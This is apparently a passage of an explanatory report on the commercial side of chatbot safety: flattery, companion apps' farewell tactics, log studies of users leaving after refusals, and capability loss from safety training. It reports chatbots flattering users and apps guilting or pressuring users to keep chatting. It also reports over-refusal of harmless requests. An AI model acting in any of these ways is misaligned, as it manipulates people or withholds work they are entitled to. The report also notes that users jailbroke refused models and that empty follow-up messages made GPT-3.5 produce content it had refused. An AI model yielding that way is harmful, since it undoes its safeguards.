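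Participants often called the flattering chatbot objective, fair or honest. The preprint suggests that their preferences might change once they recognized the flattery, but neither version of the paper tests this. The question matters commercially because customers who use a chatbot for months have more time to notice flattery than participants who use it once.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

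Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and have more to gain from keeping people online. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user and collected 200 farewell replies from each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never used these tactics, so such products can work without them.

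The researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. The companion answered with one of six replies, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, in a short exchange from a fictional app and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

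| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Plea not to abandon the companion | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pretending to hold the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

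All five tactics kept people talking, but enjoyment wasn't the reason. The hint worked by making people curious, while the other tactics drew many replies that were merely polite or irritated. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it didn't need an established relationship.

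Training this behaviour away would reduce measured engagement. Whether it would also reduce revenue depends on the tactic and on how the app makes money. Pleas and restraint gained less than a minute and raised the intention to quit by 24 to 28 points, so an app that removed them might earn more overall. The hint gained the most time and had no detectable effect on the intention to quit, so companies have the most reason to keep it. Extra minutes are worth most to apps that show advertising, as PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai did. For apps that charge a flat subscription, extra minutes mainly add to computing costs unless they also make people more likely to renew.

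The experiment on quitting may make the hint look slightly safer than it is. For its control reply, the researchers replaced the warm goodbye from the chat experiment with the curt "Okay. That's all for now." If that put some people off, it would have raised the baseline and hidden part of any penalty for the hint. Participants also saw the hint only once. Users who get it every evening may tire of it, particularly if nothing interesting ever follows.

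### Users also punish unsafe answers

Consumers disapprove of some unsafe chatbot behaviour even without a regulator's involvement. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues examined conversations with two companion chatbots, tested several commercial ones and ran an experiment on consumers' reactions. Mental health crises came up in a minority of conversations, but too many to ignore, and the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond to it properly. Consumers reacted badly to risky answers, which the researchers say could damage the companies' reputations.

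*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, cites an analysis of 3,200 mental health conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Crisis messages, including talk of suicide or killing, appeared in 37% of the conversations. When experimenters sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps, more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

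In the consumer experiment, participants also reacted negatively to unhelpful answers. A company can't protect itself simply by training its model to refuse whenever someone mentions suicide, because a refusal is also unhelpful. Training the model to recognise the crisis and respond usefully is commercially safer, and in this case it improves both safety and user satisfaction.

In these experiments, people penalised harm they could recognise, such as a threatening goodbye or a reckless answer to someone in distress. They did not penalise flattery, which they took for honesty, or the hint, although they rated the hint as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. Customer pressure may therefore be enough to remove the crudest behaviour, but subtler behaviour may stay profitable until users learn to spot it or someone else objects.

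### Intentions are not purchases

Almost all of these results come from questionnaires. The participants were paid and had no subscription to cancel. As with Arena's votes, a bad rating had no consequences for them, so real customers may tolerate more than these answers suggest. They may also tolerate less if a refusal interrupts something that matters to them. The experiments provide little evidence about business buyers, who often choose a model for other people to use.

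The farewell study is the main exception, because it recorded both what people did and what they said, and the two differed. Replies that pretended to hold the user by the arm quadrupled the time people stayed but produced the strongest intention to quit. A company that tracked only minutes and messages would have counted them as a success. De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps already have high long-run churn, even though their sessions are as long as those of gaming platforms. Time spent in a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how long a customer will stay.

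## Whether users leave a conversation after a refusal

Most of those experiments used imagined requests. Conversation logs show whether people with requests of their own continued after a refusal. In the *RAW* study, Kireyev used two public collections of logs to estimate how often a refusal makes people stop writing.

The first, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from a demo site where visitors could try many models in 2023. Kireyev kept only the conversations in which the visitor had picked a single model to talk to. The second, WildChat, comes from a chatbot that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes WildChat as closer to everyday use, and LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more odd or badly defined tasks.

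Kireyev's data cover 354,127 English conversations with 15 models. Four models appear in two samples each, which makes 19 samples. The LMSYS samples and three of the WildChat samples contain ordinary traffic. The other seven WildChat samples contain only risky prompts.

### Separating the refusal from the request

The study looks only at the first exchange and measures whether the user then continues the same conversation. GPT-5.4-mini labels the chatbot's first answer as a refusal or not, and a second model, WildGuard, labels the answers that GPT-5.4-mini can't.

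Kireyev then drops every conversation whose first prompt gets a risk score of 0.01 or less from OpenAI's moderation tool. This low threshold removes the plainly innocent prompts, which models seldom refuse, but keeps many that are only slightly suspect.

The comparison relies on models sometimes answering the same request differently. For example, ten conversations with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 open with an identical request for an episode of an *Encanto* series in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Which users got a refusal was random, as in an experiment.

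Pairing such twins is the simplest way to use this luck, but most prompts have no close match. For Vicuna-13b, an early open model, pairing on both wording and risk produced 61 pairs from 537 refusals. So the main estimate uses every conversation in the risky pool. It converts each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers that are similar for prompts with similar content, and adds the moderation score. From these, statistical models predict two things for each conversation:

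- the chance that the user would write again if the chatbot answered
- the chance that the chatbot would refuse, here called *r*

For each conversation, take the actual outcome (1 if the user wrote again, 0 if not) and subtract the predicted chance of writing again after an answer. The effect of a refusal is then

**average difference among refused conversations − weighted average difference among answered ones**

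where each answered conversation has the weight *r* / (1 − *r*). The first term compares refused users with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects the prediction, and relies most on answered prompts that the chatbot was likely to refuse.

In one of the nine *Encanto* refusals, the predicted chance of another message was 29% and the user left, a difference of −0.29. The user who got the episode had a predicted chance of 37% and also left, a difference of −0.37. That conversation has a weight of about 1, so subtracting its difference adds about 0.37. The pair is no evidence that the refusal drove anyone away, which makes sense because both users left.

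Statisticians call this method *doubly robust* because, in large samples, the result is right if either set of predictions is right. The result applies only to conversations that the chatbot actually refused, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the chatbot began refusing other prompts.

### What a refusal costs

Thirteen of the 19 samples had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. The effects below are in percentage points of re-engagement.

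| Model | Sample | Risky prompts refused | Effect of a refusal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky | 4% | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | WildChat, risky | 16% | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 8% | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | WildChat, risky | 9% | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 9% | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
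| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 24% | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 4% | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 37% | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 13% | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 13% | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 14% | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base model) | LMSYS | 24% | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
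| GPT-3.5 | WildChat, risky | 9% | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven samples, a refusal clearly lowered re-engagement, by between 2.9 and 17.4 points. In relative terms, it cut the chance of another message in those samples by between a quarter and a half. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

The loss per refusal fell with each GPT-4 release, from 17.4 points for the March version to 13.4 for November and 9.8 for January. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the decline could be chance, and the users changed as well as the model. Averaged over all risky conversations, the loss was about 0.7 points for March, 2.2 for November and 0.9 for January. This average rose and then fell because the refusal rate did, and the March version refused least often.

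A refusal from GPT-4o lowered the share of users who wrote again by 7.6 percentage points in the general sample and 2.9 in the risky one, though both used the same version of the model on the same site. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends partly on who is asking. Some of the difference arises because fewer users in the risky sample would have stayed anyway. The study's figures imply that about 18% of the refused users in the general sample would have written again after an answer, but only 10% in the risky one. Relative to those rates, refusals cut re-engagement by 42% and 29%, so the two effects are proportionally much closer.

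By the same calculation, only 1 or 2% of the users GPT-4.1-mini refused would have written again if it had answered, so its refusals could have driven away very few people. The result for this model therefore doesn't show that people have stopped minding refusals from newer models.

Llama-13b is the only model in the table with no post-training, and Kireyev takes its null result as a sign that refusals drive users away when the model is safety-trained. But base models are also poor at answering questions, and that alone could explain the result. Users may be little more likely to leave after a refusal than after a rambling continuation of their prompt.

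### Why the raw gap misleads

Most of the drop in Koala-13b's gap, from 21 points to 3, came from adjusting for what people had asked. Matching conversations only on riskiness, as measured by a moderation score, still left a gap of 16 points. Prompts with the same score can have nothing else in common. In the Vicuna-13b data, matching on the score paired a request for Python code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

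Koala's 3-point loss is also uncertain. Comparing pairs of closely matching prompts, which cover only part of the sample, gives a loss of 10.6 points. The two methods typically differ by only about 1 point across the 13 samples, but for some models they differ much more.

The raw gap can also understate how much refusals discourage users from continuing. In the risky sample for GPT-4o-mini, users who were refused were 2 percentage points more likely to write again than users who got an answer. After adjustment, they were 4.9 points less likely, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

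### People who write again to try again

GPT-3.5's refusals appear to have made users more likely to continue the conversation. Kireyev used a model to read the messages that followed these refusals. Among those with any text, 78% repeated the refused request or pressed harder for it. Attempts to trick GPT-3.5 into ignoring its limits, known as *jailbreaks*, made up 17.3%, compared with 4.6% after an answer. Of all the follow-ups, 41% were empty. Sending an empty message made GPT-3.5 respond again, often with what it had just refused to produce.

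A fairly small number of determined users may explain the result. The 8.2-point gain would be statistically significant if every conversation were counted as independent, but allowing for repeated conversations by the same users made the margin of error more than six times as wide. Comparing near-identical prompts from different users reduced the estimated gain from 7.0 points to 1.9.

Users often retried after refusals by the other models too. Across all 13 samples, 58% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% were jailbreak attempts. Complaints made up 8%, compared with 1% after an answer. Measures of re-engagement therefore count many annoyed users as retained, and Kireyev argues that the true loss of *satisfied* use is at least as large as the measured loss.

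Older evidence from Chai, a companion app, suggests that retries, where users ask the chatbot to redo a reply, are a bad sign for a business. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) tested small models that steered the chatbot towards certain replies. Steering towards replies that kept the conversation going raised the number of users still active after 30 days by 12%. Steering towards replies that users did not retry raised it by 25%. Neither test was about refusals, but the second suggests that unsatisfying replies may reduce retention in a way that counting further messages would not show.

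The measure can also overcount departures, because a refused user who opens a new conversation and tries again counts as having left. One person sent the November 2023 GPT-4 the same question about building a Second World War game twice in a month, got one refusal and one answer, and continued the conversation only after the answer. If the refusal came first, this user was counted as having left but in fact came back. Such cases may be common, since in the three largest samples both conversations come from the same internet address in about four-fifths of the matched pairs.

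### The loss over all conversations

The general sample for GPT-4o allows a full calculation, because it contains harmless prompts in their usual proportion. Of its 14,848 conversations, 5,822 (39.2%) opened with a risky prompt. GPT-4o refused 540 of those, or 9.3%, and each refusal cost 7.6 points:

**0.392 × 0.093 × 7.6 ≈ 0.28 points**

That is one lost follow-up in roughly 360 conversations. Based on the confidence interval for the loss per refusal, the total could be between 0.1 and 0.5 points. The estimate is less than a third of the rough 0.9 points in the first section, which used the November 2023 GPT-4. That model refused more often and lost more follow-ups per refusal. The same calculation gives about 0.3 points for Vicuna-33b and 0.2 for Vicuna-13b.

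*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of how slow answers affect users, reports that users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies on WildChat. A loss of 0.28 percentage points would reduce that rate by about 1.6%.

The calculation leaves out refusals of prompts below the risk threshold and refusals after the first exchange. Omitting the lower-risk prompts probably matters little. Refusals made up 4.2% of all GPT-4o's answers in this sample, so even if each had lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 points, the average drop per answer would be 0.3 points. Omitting later refusals could matter more. On WildChat, 73.5% of later replies lead to another message, so a refusal at that stage is more likely to interrupt a conversation that would have continued.

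However, 39% is a far higher share of risky prompts than one would expect in an office product, for example. If only 5% of prompts were risky and nothing else changed, the loss would be 0.04 points.

Liu and colleagues also found that refusals account for little of users' dissatisfaction. They took samples of 1,000 answers from the same two sources and compared answers that drew negative feedback with answers that drew praise and with random answers. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints. But a WildChat sample of 1,000 had fewer than ten refusals, too few to detect a difference. The method also misses users who left without replying.

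### How sturdy the estimates are

The method assumes that nothing beyond the prompt's content and moderation score affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. A jailbreak phrase that the model responds to but the list of numbers doesn't capture would break this assumption. In six of the 13 samples, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to account for the result. Only four of those six are among the seven samples with a clear loss.

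Refusals are also less random than the *Encanto* example suggests. The statistical model correctly identifies the refused prompt 90% of the time when given one refused and one answered prompt from the November 2023 GPT-4 sample. Most refusals therefore depended on the prompt, and the natural experiment is limited to borderline requests. The conclusion still holds for this version, because near-verbatim pairs give a loss of 11.7 points, close to the main estimate. For the January 2024 version, they give a loss of 3.3 points instead of 9.8, with an interval that includes zero.

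Mislabelled answers are a smaller worry. When Kireyev repeated the analysis using only WildGuard to identify refusals, six of the seven clear losses remained, though most were somewhat smaller. The seventh, Vicuna-13b's, fell from 7.1 points to 1.8 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The intervals in this repeat analysis did not account for repeated users.

The estimates also combine all styles of refusal. For the November 2023 GPT-4, the estimated drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones. This fits Arena voters' preference for longer refusals, but the two intervals overlap.

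More seriously, the method works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat, Meta's cautious chat model of 2023, refused 68% of risky prompts. Nearly half of those prompts had a predicted chance of refusal above 90%, which leaves few answered prompts for comparison. The estimated loss was 24.5 points per refusal, but the interval was 23 points wide, so Kireyev left the estimate out of the main results. At face value, it would mean a loss of 1.7 points over all of the model's conversations, six times the figure for GPT-4o. The two early Claude models had too few refusals in the logs for a precise estimate, and the interval for Claude 1 runs from a loss of 53 points to a gain of 3. The small total loss for GPT-4o therefore can't be taken as typical of stricter models.

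### Other users, newer models

Kireyev warns against applying these figures to consumer products, because both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers. Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, says WildChat's users were mostly developers or people connected with IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would avoid on a site with registration. They also paid nothing. Someone testing a free chatbot may be less bothered by a refusal than a subscriber with a deadline, or may leave immediately when a subscriber would rephrase the request.

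Behaviour over time also differs between users of WildChat and users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mass-market assistant. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that Copilot users made 10 to 30% fewer kinds of request by the end of their recorded use, while WildChat's light and moderate users branched out. A refusal may matter more to someone who relies on a chatbot for a few regular tasks than to someone who is exploring.

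The newest model in the study, GPT-4.1-mini, was released in April 2025, and the logs end in July 2025. No public log study has measured refusals by the models that people pay for in late 2026.

### Leaving a chat is not leaving a product

A user who leaves a conversation after a refusal may still return later, but no published log study has tracked whether refused users come back. Chen and colleagues measured both outcomes for slow answers, using data from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two chatbots. Answers slowed down when a model's provider was busy, regardless of what the visitor had asked. Doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. The effect on returning to the site within a week was small and indistinguishable from zero.

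Waiting annoys people differently from a refusal, and they may resent being turned down for longer. But the result shows that a measurable loss within conversations can occur without a detectable loss of visitors. If the effect were similar on WildChat, doubling everyone's wait would prevent more than four times as many follow-up messages as GPT-4o's refusals did.

Retention can also improve without any change in the time people spend chatting. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week experiment on a live conversational product, with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version raised the share of users still active after seven days by 2.6 percentage points, while active minutes per user stayed the same.

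### Why companies rarely publish a direct test

A company with subscribers could settle much of this with an A/B test, giving a random group a model that refuses less often and comparing renewals some months later. Besides the obstacles described in the first section, such a test can't cover a competitor's model or one no longer in service, whereas researchers can still analyse old logs.

The ethical objection to answering risky prompts is much weaker for over-refusals, because answering more harmless requests endangers nobody and companies already try to do so. A large company could also collect a large enough sample. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, detecting a 0.28-point change in re-engagement from a base of 17.6% requires about 300,000 conversations in each group. ChatGPT has that many in a very short time, but a small platform might need months. Detecting a change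 in cancellations could require far more conversations, since one refusal in a month of use is unlikely to decide whether somebody renews.

Large companies may well have run such tests privately, but publishing a figure for the losses from refusals would give rivals useful information and critics of the safeguards a number to quote. Kireyev raises a related concern that a company could use the log method to increase engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

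The closest published experiments come from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the July 2024 launch, each new version went to a random group of users for a week, while another group kept the old one. Seven of these eight versions increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and, for a different version, 19.4% in how much they used them.

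Over the whole project, refusals of harmless requests in user traffic fell from more than 20% of answers to less than 5%, and the share of answers with a preachy tone also fell. Fewer refusals may not explain the growth, because the versions also followed instructions better, repeated themselves less and gained the ability to generate images. Refusals also did not fall steadily, and they rose sharply in some of the versions before launch.

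Meta tested some of these changes separately. Adding image generation on request increased how regularly people used the characters by 1.7%, and a different training algorithm increased it by 1.5%. Nie and colleagues report no test of two versions that differed only in how often they refused.

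## What safety training does to test scores

Users notice refusals, but they can't easily tell whether safety training has also made a model worse at maths or programming. That would affect ordinary requests as well as risky ones. Researchers check for this by giving a model the same capability tests before and after the training.

### Early results: small models lost, large ones didn't

Some of the first measurements used a prompt instead of training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave raw language models a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, which the models tended to imitate. The models ranged from about 10 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt lowered the small models' scores on tests such as programming problems, presumably because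 it confused them, but larger models did about as well with it as without it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered the model's scores on two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. OpenAI then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning, so that each update also trained the model to predict ordinary writing. This raised all four scores and brought HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but the other three stayed below it. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. In tests on the smallest version, the declines remained even at 100 times the usual penalty.

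InstructGPT's losses are weak evidence about safety training, because its training did not include harmlessness, as Bai, Jones and colleagues pointed out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained their own models at Anthropic on two sets of human choices, one about helpfulness and one collected by people trying to provoke harmful answers. On seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, this training lowered the small models' scores. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher when given a question on its own, and equally well when it came with worked examples. The training also improved the programming scores of models already specialised in code. Bai and colleagues warned that researchers who studied only small models could draw the wrong conclusions about large ones.

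All of these comparisons start from a raw model, so the gain from learning to answer questions at all can hide a loss caused by the harmlessness examples.

OpenAI released the first large *reasoning model*, o1, in September 2024. Such models write out long working before they answer, and developers often train them with automatic checks on the result. A reasoning model can already follow instructions and solve hard problems before safety training begins, so the training has fewer abilities to add and more that it could damage than it did with earlier models.

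### The safety tax experiments

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this damage with a simplified version of the process behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The process has two stages:

1. Reasoning training turns an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model.
2. Safety training then teaches the reasoning model to refuse harmful requests.

For the first stage, the researchers downloaded finished models, mainly s1.1-32B, which other researchers had built from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. For the second stage, they used supervised fine-tuning, with five passes through 1,000 example answers.

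The researchers compared two sets of examples. In *DirectRefusal*, the model's private thinking is always the sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In *SafeChain*, the thinking is several paragraphs long. When someone asks for classified details of FBI investigations, for example, the thinking covers whether the person is curious or malicious, the relevant law, and who could be hurt, and then the model refuses.

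The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (500 maths problems). To test safety, the researchers asked 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to measure how many answers were harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
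| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training raised the average score by almost 23 points but more than tripled the share of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers but lowered the average by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. SafeChain lowered the average by 7 points but removed only half of the harmful answers. The DirectRefusal training run took ten minutes on eight processors, so even a brief safety stage can lower scores a lot. The AIME figures are the least reliable because the test has only 30 problems, and SafeChain's 10-point loss there is a difference of three problems.

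Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models of the same size, a DeepSeek model and LIMO, using only GPQA to measure reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

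The experiment supports a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that this sequence of training seems to make a trade-off unavoidable. They used only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledged that reinforcement learning might behave differently. Their second stage contained only refusals, while DeepSeek's report, which they quote, describes a second stage that improves helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining the model's reasoning. The experiment therefore left out the part of DeepSeek's process most likely to protect test scores.

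The safety measure is also stricter than many customers would want. For example, it counts a question asking for the "f word" in Spanish as harmful. The reasoning model found the word after a long search. The SafeChain version didn't refuse, but its answer was wrong.

### Why refusals could damage mathematics

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce every word of its training examples. Five passes through DirectRefusal train the model on the same six-word thought 5,000 times. None of the examples contains a difficult problem or long reasoning, so nothing in the training counteracts a general shift towards thinking briefly and giving up. Because the same parameters produce refusals and mathematical reasoning, the shift can spread from refusals to mathematics.

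Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, proposed a broader explanation. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so their style differs from that of the model in training. Learning to imitate them pulls the model away from its own way of writing, which its reasoning depends on. To test this, they had the model rewrite each example's thinking and answer in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. They kept the original when a rewrite was too long or contained commentary on the task instead of a response to it.

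The experiments used three sets of safety examples to train the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, and one of those sets, DirectRefusal, to train the 32-billion-parameter version as well. Each score is the average of four tests, and the set of tests differs slightly between the two model sizes.

| Safety examples | Model size | Before | After original examples | After rewritten examples | Share of loss removed |
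|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 7B | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |
| DirectRefusal | 32B | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting lowered the average share of safe answers on three tests from 99.5% to 96.3% for the smaller model and from 97.0% to 93.9% for the larger one. With the other two sets, the share stayed almost the same.

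The results suggest that safety training can lower test scores even when the data contains more than short refusals. STAR-1 includes deliberate reasoning about safety policies, and R1-ACT works through the request in three fixed steps, yet both did serious damage. The results also support Xie and colleagues' explanation that familiar style helps, but they don't rule out another. Rewriting DirectRefusal replaces one repeated sentence with many different ones, so the benefit could come from variety, familiar style or both.

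Xie and colleagues also found that the models whose answers to maths problems differed most from the original model's scored worst. This is weaker evidence, because a wrong answer will naturally look different from a right one. The researchers attribute part of the change in wording to models repeating stock safety phrases from training. If the models did this on maths problems, some of the lost score reflects needless refusals rather than a lost ability to do maths. Customers would find those refusals as useless as wrong answers, but a company could fix them more easily.

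The mildest training method did not measurably lower test scores. Instead of changing all the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained a small set of additional ones at a lower learning rate. With the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, the reasoning average rose slightly, from 57.8 to 59.2, while the share of safe answers rose from 38% to 99%. With the original examples, the same method left the safety scores unchanged, so that run probably changed the model very little. The difference between the two runs comes from one small model and needs to be replicated.

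### What reinforcement learning costs

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach Huang and colleagues had left out. After a warm-up on 100 examples, its method uses reinforcement learning with four safety rewards. The model is rewarded for assessing the danger in its thinking, for keeping its thinking and answer free of harmful content, for making the two agree, and for including useful advice when it refuses. The paper calls these rewards verifiable, but OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns them, so they depend on a model's judgment rather than a fixed check like the one for a sum.

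Two features protect reasoning. The training mixes safety prompts with problems in maths, programming and other subjects. It also adjusts any safety update that would harm performance on those problems. Each update has a direction, a list of numbers that gives the change to every parameter. Call the direction that improves safety *s* and the one that improves reasoning *r*. If they conflict, meaning that their product *s·r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

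**s − (s·r / r·r) × r**

This removes the part of the safety update that points against reasoning and keeps the rest. In a model with two parameters, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2), the corrected update is (0, 2), which still improves safety but no longer undoes the reasoning update. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the skills that the practice problems represent.

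The table compares SAVeR² with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which here used a single reward based on whether the answer was safe. Reasoning scores are averages over five tests of maths, programming and knowledge, and safety scores over several safety tests.

| Model size | Reasoning before | After GRPO | After SAVeR² | Safety before | Safety after SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
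| 1.5B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14B | 73.4 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

Even the standard method lowered scores by only 1 to 4 points, far less than supervised fine-tuning did in the earlier experiments. SAVeR² removed about four-fifths of that loss for the 7-billion-parameter model and all of it for the other two. The small gains are weak evidence of improvement. The 14-billion-parameter model's average rose by half a point, but it would have fallen slightly if the model had solved one fewer AIME problem.

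The averages also hide losses on particular tests. The 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, which could matter a good deal to customers who pay for help with code. Without the correction to the safety updates, the score would have fallen to 32.5%, so the correction helped only a little. These scores also appear to come from a version of the model that refused almost half the harmless prompts in tests of over-refusal, a problem that capability tests don't measure.

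Sun and colleagues also applied their method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.3%, on the general knowledge test MMLU, the only capability test they report for it. Of the models in these experiments, this one is the closest to a commercial model.

The drop in test scores after safety training depends heavily on the training recipe and the starting model, so no single percentage can describe it. Xie's and Sun's teams each trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on STAR-1 and tested it on MATH-500. Scores fell from 81.4% to 54.3% for Xie's model and from 92.8% to 90.4% for Sun's.

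Older remedies had similar results. Wang and colleagues describe a study of several ways to limit the losses from training on human preferences. Merging models worked best in that study, but a slight loss remained.

### Putting safety into the first stage of training

Developers could avoid a separate safety stage by including some of the safety material in the text a model learns from at the start. *Alignment Pretraining* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models built this way. About 1% of their training text was artificial documents in which AI systems chose the right option over a tempting but harmful one. On questions that offered such a choice, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%.

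All the models then received the same further training, including ordinary safety examples, so they differed mainly in the added documents. Across seven capability tests, the model trained without the documents averaged 49%, while the model that had them throughout averaged 45%. The largest losses were on simple science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of initial training, known as *midtraining*, reduced the average loss to 2 percentage points.

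These losses add to any caused by the later safety training, so the method doesn't remove the loss that Huang and colleagues measured. It also addresses a different danger, since the documents teach a model not to deceive people or seek power, while refusals mostly concern people who want to misuse it. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so part of the 2 to 4 points may be chance.

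### Removing a skill on purpose

In all these cases the lower scores are an unwanted side effect, but in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI lowered a score deliberately. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the midtraining text and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. It kept general programming in the training.

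*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, in The Indian Express, reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without its safety measures scored 90.5%. The share of failed attempts doubled from 9.5% to 19%, though the released model still did better than its predecessor.

Moonshot had a reason to remove the skill instead of training the model to refuse. It planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. The company can't monitor what people do with the weights after downloading them, and training away refusals is easier than teaching the model knowledge it never acquired.

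*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that even with the change, Kimi led the open-weight models in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis by early December. But that ranking only compares Kimi with its rivals, and the published comparison between the versions with and without the material covers only hacking. Nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether removing the material also made Kimi worse at ordinary programming.

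Some customers may still miss the skill, because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot itself says open models can help organisations secure old software. A company that sells security testing might choose another model, but most other customers would not notice. An AI company can estimate the revenue lost from a deliberate cut more easily than from a general decline, because it knows which customers are affected.

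### Whether customers would notice

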